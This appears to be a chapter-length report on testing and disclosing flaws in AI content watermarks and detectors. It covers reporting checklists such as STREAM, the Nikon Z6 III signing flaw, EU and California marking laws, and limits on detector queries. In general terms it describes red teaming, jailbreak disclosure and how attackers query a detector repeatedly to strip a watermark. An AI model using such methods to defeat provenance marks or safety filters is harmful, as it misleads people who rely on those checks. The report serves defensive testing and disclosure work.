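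Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's prompt, model version and cut-off score, and any relevant expertise of the people who checked its decisions. Their annotator could tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

Disclosure should cover tools as well as money. Kazempourradi and colleagues state that Anthropic's Claude drafted their paper and wrote much of the code for running and analysing the benchmark, while the researchers designed the study and reviewed the results. Claude's role is less of a concern because the code is public.

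The vendor should see the findings before publication, and the report should include the vendor's response even if the tester disagrees with it. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies concerned, considered the objections, and published the details in an appendix.

### Why the computer belongs in the report

Kazempourradi and colleagues used the same detector to read the watermarks in the same 13 files, twelve video clips and one image, on a Linux server with an AMD processor and on an Apple laptop. For two of the clips, the computers disagreed on one or two of the watermark's 256 bits.

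To find the cause, the researchers saved the colour frames that each computer had produced from the video and ran both sets through the detector on both machines. The detectors agreed almost exactly when given the same frames, but a detector's output changed, sometimes by enough to flip a bit, when it was given frames from the other machine. The difference came from the step that converts video colours into red, green and blue values. Both computers used the same version of the conversion software, so a report that listed only software versions would not have shown the cause.

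Two wrong bits make no difference to a test that needs 167 of 256 to agree, but they would make a look-up fail if it needs the exact identifier. The Marr–Hildreth hash, an older fingerprinting method, was affected more. It gave different codes on two machines for 89 per cent of 200 image files, although each file was identical on both. For 23 files, the codes differed so much that they no longer counted as a match. PDQ gave the same code on both machines every time.

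The report should therefore name the processor, the operating system and any graphics chip that did the computing. It also helps to publish a few reference files with the exact output the tester got from them. A second tester can run these first and, if the output differs, hold off on the rest until the cause is known. Reference files are even more useful for an online tool, because the tester can't see the server.

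A second tester who runs the agency's 200 images through the same version of the tool should get the same 142 successes and 58 failures on the crop test, because chance plays no part in it. Even a change to 139 successes would mean that something in the tool or the computer was different. With 200 fresh images, the second result could differ from the first by about nine percentage points through chance alone. Both kinds of repetition are useful, but anyone reporting a "failed replication" has to state which kind it was.

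### Current reporting guidance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed checklist, written for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum standard and a standard for full credit. A report gets credit for stating, for example, which threat a test addresses, which score would rule a danger in or out, and whether the evaluators chose that score before they ran the test. It gets no credit for details that appear only in another paper.

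STREAM assesses the reporting of a test, not its quality, so a company could describe a badly flawed test and still meet every criterion, though a full description lets outsiders find the flaws. Its first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming, although many of the same criteria apply. Its checklist has no separate entries for attackers' hours, file hashes or funding sources.

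Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not even partly met by any. No report gave an example question, full details of how the evaluators had prompted the model, or the findings that would have changed the company's conclusions. Coverage also varied by test within OpenAI's report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another.

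The comparison is limited because all three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. The gaps are still instructive because the companies could have filled many of them with a sentence or two.

Government guidance has a similar gap. In January 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, published a draft on running and reporting automated tests of language models, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, under the draft, evaluators should document what they want to measure and how they will use the results, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. These practices apply equally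 well to the picture agency, but the draft covers only automated benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), best-practice guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red teaming, even where testers can automate them.

Two other documents are more general. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. It could help someone test something that no benchmark covers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out principles for all kinds of evaluators, not only those who run automated tests.

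Someone who red-teams a watermark or a safety filter therefore has to combine several sources when reporting the results. STREAM is the best starting point for the claim, scoring and interpretation. Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for comparing attack success rates cover much of what STREAM lacks on attackers and attempts. The report can follow Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark in recording file hashes, the environment and reference outputs.

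### Withholding dangerous detail

The agency's four conditions represent ordinary handling, so the tester can publish every setting. A complete description of a deliberate attack, however, would be instructions for removing the watermark. The public report can still give the general type of attack, the attacker's skill level, the hours and number of queries used, the success rate with its interval, and whether the pictures remained usable. The tester leaves out the code, the exact settings and the working examples.

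To keep such a report credible, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The report can also show test questions with the dangerous parts blacked out. Their sample question about modifying a pathogen leaves out the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but readers still learn what kind of answer it requires and that it is slightly harder than the typical question in the test.

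An outside body that reviews a test should state whether it read the files, repeated the test or tried its own attacks, because saying that it saw the material is much weaker support than saying that it got the same result. To repeat the test, it needs the original items, the attack code, the scoring rule, the reference outputs and access to the version tested. Access may be the hardest part to arrange because the vendor may have since replaced that version, so the tester should ask the vendor to keep a working copy.

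The public report can also include a hash of the whole confidential package. If the outside body later computes the same hash, readers know that nobody changed the contents after publication. If the package holds only a short prompt, someone could discover it by hashing many likely prompts until one matched. Adding a long random string to the package before hashing it prevents this.

How much to withhold depends on what is already public. Wan and colleagues plan to release all their model responses for research, including harmful ones, with a content warning. They used published attacks on openly available models, so the release would give attackers little new information. A new attack on a product that millions of people use calls for more caution, at least until the vendor fixes the weakness.

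Testers also keep material private so that developers can't train their systems on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they have not seen. Outsiders then have to trust NIST's choice of items. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example to give readers a sense of the test while keeping the other items private.

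A company can use any rule that allows secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. Under STREAM, developers largely judge for themselves which details are too dangerous to publish. The independent body's statement would be more useful if it also confirmed that each omission was necessary and that the withheld material contains no failure missing from the public summary.

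## Disclosure, repair and legal duties

The picture agency's tester found that, after cropping, the agency's tool could no longer read the watermark in 58 of 200 images. The tester still has to decide when to tell the agency, how long to wait before publishing, and what will count as a repair.

### From private notice to publication

Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor confirms and repairs it, and the details are then made public. The finder normally sets a deadline, because a vendor that could delay publication indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, generally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days for a repair and, if the vendor meets that deadline, 30 more for users to install it.

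How long to delay publishing a result depends on who would benefit from knowing it. Anyone can crop a picture, so the agency's crop result tells attackers almost nothing useful, while customers who rely on the watermark need to hear about it soon. A week or two is enough for the agency to check the result. If the tester had found a way to make the tool flag genuine photographs, there would be good reason to wait for a repair before publishing.

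The private notice should include the files, their hashes, the tool's version and the results. The agency can then confirm the finding by repeating the test on the same files.

The agency can repair the fault in two ways. It can strengthen the watermark, but images it has already sold will keep the weaker mark. Or it can make the detector more sensitive, which also helps with old images but may cause more false alarms. In that case, the tester has to repeat both the crop test and the test on 3,000 genuine photographs.

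A retest on the original 200 images shows whether the repair fixed the reported misses. The tester also needs a fresh sample to check that the repair works more generally, because the agency has had the original files and may have tuned its repair to them. Repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. Under the rule of no more than four misses in 200, a watermark with a true detection rate of exactly 95 per cent passes 2.6 per cent of the time. If the agency submits five repairs and none lifts the rate above 95 per cent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 12 per cent. The published account should therefore list every retest, including the failed ones.

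### Nikon's signing camera

In Nikon's case, publication came first. On 27 August 2025 the company released software that let its Z6 III camera attach signed C2PA manifests to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness". According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the function was technically still in beta.

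A week later the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture the camera had not taken. In the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025), a user called snapsy, evidently Horshack, wrote on 3 September that he had found the flaw that day. He had already described it in public, and the photography site DPReview had an article about it on its front page. DPReview and PetaPixel both asked Nikon for comment, and the company may have first heard of the problem from them. Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service the next day.

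On 12 September Horshack showed that his camera had signed a wholly AI-made picture. A week later, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon Rumors published the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* (2025). Nikon told users that the credentials on pictures they had already signed were no longer valid and could not serve as proof of provenance.

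This harmed photographers who had done nothing wrong, but Nikon had no good alternative. The flaw had existed since launch, so no cut-off date would have separated safe signatures from unsafe ones. A newsroom that had published one of these photographs would need other evidence of its origin, such as the camera's original file or the photographer's account.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension also left a gap, because it stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates but left existing ones on people's cameras until the owners next synchronised those cameras with Nikon's cloud service.

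Revocation was meant to deal with those cameras, but it works only if validators check for it. Horshack found that the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default. When he forced the check, his forged pictures failed. He asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic. heise online also reported that other checking sites still accepted the forgeries. Golaszewski and colleagues saw the same failure months later. They date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel's account implies that it had taken effect by 22 September.

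Some validators skip the online check on purpose. Encypher documents a C2PA verifier that never contacts the certificate's issuer and reads only the status that the signer attached to the manifest. The same file, trust lists and validation time therefore always produce the same report, which makes tests repeatable. But a status attached in early September 2025 would show a Nikon certificate as good, because Nikon had not yet revoked it.

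Immediate publication led Nikon to suspend the service within two days. But it also left the method public for 16 days before Nikon announced the revocation, while cameras with certificates could still sign. A private report would have let Nikon revoke the certificates first. Other organisations maintain the validators, which also needed fixing, so the finder would have had to notify those organisations too. The service was new and had few users, so publishing at once probably did little harm. Doing the same would be much harder to defend for a service that newsrooms already relied on.

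Z System User, a site about Nikon cameras, thought the repair was probably simple and criticised Nikon for relying on its own engineers and on secrecy. But Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year later. The multiple-exposure flaw may not have been the only obstacle, because Horshack had also doubted that the cameras stored their signing keys in the secure hardware that C2PA recommends.

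### Flaws in AI systems

Coordinated disclosure suits a flaw that one vendor can confirm with one demonstration and remove with one update. A jailbreak may work on only some attempts, so confirming it requires measuring how often it succeeds. It may also work on several companies' models, so telling one company leaves the others exposed. The vendor may block the reported wording without removing the underlying weakness, as happened in the cycle of attack and repair between AISI and OpenAI.

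*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the model for disclosing software flaws to AI. Testers would report flaws on a standard form, companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. The broad scope matters because a company's security programme may reject a report that doesn't involve a break-in, even if the report shows that the company's tool puts AI labels on real photographs. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks, for example, has no obvious place for such a report.

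Outside testers also take legal risks. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing a tester or closing the tester's account, and it applies less clearly to someone who measures misleading labels than to someone who looks for security holes. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend accounts because of it.

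Anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. A promise to protect researchers can exclude most of these people if it depends on conduct the company can check afterwards, such as reporting the flaw promptly, leaving other people's data alone and not publishing dangerous output. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder because the company has to decide while the suspicious activity is still going on. An independent body that vouches for researchers in advance would help, though it would favour those with university posts over people like Horshack.

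### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

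The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, attributes the extra time to an amending law, the AI Omnibus, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In July the European Commission (2026) also issued guidelines to help authorities and companies apply Article 50 consistently. It postponed formal adoption until translations were ready.

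The article does not define a test for "robust" or "reliable". *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out how a provider can meet the four requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. However, following it is not conclusive proof that a provider has complied with the Act.

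For images, audio and video, signatories have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They can use a single method instead if they can prove it works at least as well. Under the Code, the layers are assessed together, so losing the metadata on every platform is not a breach if the watermark makes up for it.

### Three requirements and no pass mark

Under the measure on effectiveness (3.1), a solution is effective if people can get a detection result and understand what it means. The Code sets no numerical metric for this. It calls for a "user-based assessment" but leaves studies with panels of users optional, so a provider could conclude that its labels are clear without showing them to a representative group of outside users.

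Reliability (3.2) covers accuracy on unaltered content and how it varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. Signatories must show low error rates on both their own marked output and other content. As far as possible, they must test on data not used to develop the system. Such testing would have exposed a problem like Workado's, whose detector was trained only on academic writing.

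But the Code does not define "low", and its glossary makes separate false positive and false negative rates optional. A combined error rate can therefore look low even when a tool misses many AI images. In the hypothetical picture agency example, pooling the 200 cropped AI images with the 3,000 genuine photographs would give 58 errors in 3,200 checks, an error rate of 1.8 per cent, even though the tool missed 29 per cent of the cropped AI images.

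For robustness (3.3), Bontcheva and colleagues list three groups of ordinary processing:

- changes that leave everything in place, such as compression, filtering and screenshots
- changes that move things, such as cropping, rotation and time-stretching, or paraphrasing for text
- copies made through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen

This list is more demanding than most of the laboratory tests and far more demanding than the platform audits, but it does not specify settings. Removing a tenth of a picture and removing two thirds both count as cropping, so two providers could test at different strengths and both report success.

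The duty on deliberate attacks is weaker. Signatories must ensure that their solutions withstand ordinary processing, but their specific duty on attacks is only to ensure that someone assesses resilience to them. The provider decides which attacks are plausible. The Code measures success by whether the detector can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin. This measure works for forgery but poorly for removal, because a removed mark leaves nothing to examine. Providers must also use the error rates from the reliability test, which would count a removed mark as a miss.

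It is therefore unclear whether the agency's 71 per cent detection rate after cropping would satisfy the Code. Cropping is on the list, but the provider has to meet the requirement only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. An authority would have to compare the result with those of other watermarks under the same crop, and no officially recognised benchmark yet exists for that comparison.

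### Who tests, and who sees the results

Under the Code's commitment on testing, verification and compliance, the provider tests its own solution before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. A company that builds on another company's model can rely on that company's tests but remains responsible for the result. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test and report "according to internal benchmarks and industry best practices". They can choose to bring in independent experts, especially for red teaming.

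The Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, also requires each signatory to document, at a high level, how it has carried out the measures. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow EU rules, can request this documentation and access to the marking and detection tools. They must give reasons, and confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The Code does not specify who receives the performance reports, and it gives researchers and the public no right to see them. Authorities may be able to get the raw results through their general powers, but the measure on cooperation mentions only the high-level documentation.

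The Code requires signatories to monitor "substantiated" shortcomings that third parties report and to take appropriate corrective action. It sets no deadline and does not require signatories to reply or to publish the repair. Signatories must also forbid users to remove metadata marks, except for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. This exception gives testers narrow protection. It does not mention watermarks and includes no commitment by companies not to sue.

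Users must be able to download a signed copy of each detection result that includes a hash of the file, the time and an identifier for the detection tool. This could help testers a good deal, because it would be hard for a company to deny that its tool gave a particular answer. Providers must delete uploaded files immediately after the check, so this record may be the only evidence either side has in a dispute.

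### California's different approach

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed it from January. Another law, SB 1000, rewrote much of it on 30 September with immediate effect. The amended text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that people in the state can use. The earlier version applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, the threshold used in Indicator and WITNESS's census of checking tools.

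Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. It must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Providers must also offer a free public tool that reads the disclosure.

This standard would be stricter than the EU's if it did not include the words on feasibility. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of SB 1000, the senator behind the bill acknowledged that some marking methods cannot yet withstand attacks or even file compression. In practice, much will depend on what a court accepts as technically feasible, and the law does not require providers to produce the test results that would help the court decide.

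| | EU AI Act and Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Who must test | The provider, before release and regularly afterwards | No testing duty for providers |
| What the provider must document | How it carries out each measure, at a high level | Nothing about tests |
| Who may see it | Market surveillance authorities, on a reasoned request | No provision |
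| Outside reports of failure | The provider must act on substantiated ones | The provider must collect user feedback |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation |

The feedback duty is weak because the provider must use relevant feedback in "any attempt" to improve its tool but doesn't have to attempt any improvement. A single violation that lasted a year would cost the provider about $1.8 million, and only the state's Attorney General or local government lawyers can sue. TechInformed, writing before SB 1000 passed, reported that duties would begin in January 2027 for large platforms and hosting sites and in January 2028 for camera makers.

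Neither law requires a provider to publish its error rates. In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that advertises an accuracy figure without evidence, as it did with Workado, but a company can avoid that risk by not advertising a figure.

### Who may query a detector

If a detector's error rates aren't published, outsiders need access to the detector to measure them. On 6 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that it looks for marks in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The portal has daily limits, and its terms forbid bulk checking by software. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the portal's documents.

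The case for limiting detector queries is that attackers can use the results to check their work. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can change a picture, check whether the detector still finds the mark, and try again. Some attacks need thousands of queries, so a daily limit makes them slower and easier to notice. Google's portal also gives only a yes or no for images, which reveals less than a score would.

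The same limits hamper honest testers, who need to check many files. The agency's test used 3,000 untouched photographs to check a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If a portal allowed 100 checks a day, one tester would need a month to upload them, and the company might change its detector in the meantime. An attacker trying a few ordinary edits on one picture might need only a handful of checks. An attacker can also ignore the terms and open several accounts, which a researcher who plans to publish can't do.

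Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to limit the rate of queries as a defence against attacks, but require free access with no restriction on volume for regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations. A company whose public portal bars bulk checks can comply only if it gives these groups another means of access. Providers may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, because the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. Anthropic's private preview of its text detector is one such arrangement.

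Special access is the better compromise, but its value depends on who grants it. If the provider decides who counts as an independent researcher, it can turn away its critics or take months to answer them. California has no separate route for researchers. It allows providers to place reasonable limits on the public tool to address "demonstrable risks" to the AI system's security or integrity, or to prevent malicious misuse. A provider relying on the first ground would presumably have to show that the risk was real.

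A provider could also give a copy of the detector to a government institute, which would run it on researchers' files and return only the totals. Researchers would get the detector's error rates, and attackers would learn nothing about any single file. But researchers could not see which files had failed, so they could not look for the cause.

### Independence and access

The people with the most access to a system are usually the least independent of the company that makes it.

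| Tester | Usual access | Who can hold back the results |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Everything, including keys and internal scores | The company |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Often the company |
| Government institutes | Whatever the developer agrees to or the law compels | The institute, within confidentiality rules |
| Journalists and outside researchers | The same as any customer, unless the company grants more | Nobody, though the company may be able to close their accounts |

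A company's own tests are indispensable because nobody else can test a system at the same scale before release. But the company chooses which alterations to test, and may leave out an everyday edit such as cropping, which Reuters tried on Meta's detector. A company can make its tests more credible by publishing the test plan before it has the results and releasing the test files so that others can repeat the work.

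An audit paid for by the company being audited can still be useful, but the contract matters more than the auditor's reputation. An auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, and a company that controls publication can release only the flattering results. A strong contract would fix the fee in advance, let the auditor choose the test items, and guarantee the auditor's right to publish at least the success rates and the test conditions.

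AISI needs a developer's cooperation to get access, whereas the EU's market surveillance authorities can demand it. Both could help outsiders most by publishing error rates measured under the same conditions for every provider. Publishing these rates need not reveal trade secrets.

Journalists and hobbyists can publish what they like, and they test what customers get, but they can rarely tell which part of a system failed. Horshack was an exception because he owned the camera. He could examine its files at home, repeat his tests as often as he liked, and show exactly what had gone wrong. Someone who tests an online detector can't count on being able to repeat a test, because the company can change the tool overnight or close the tester's account.
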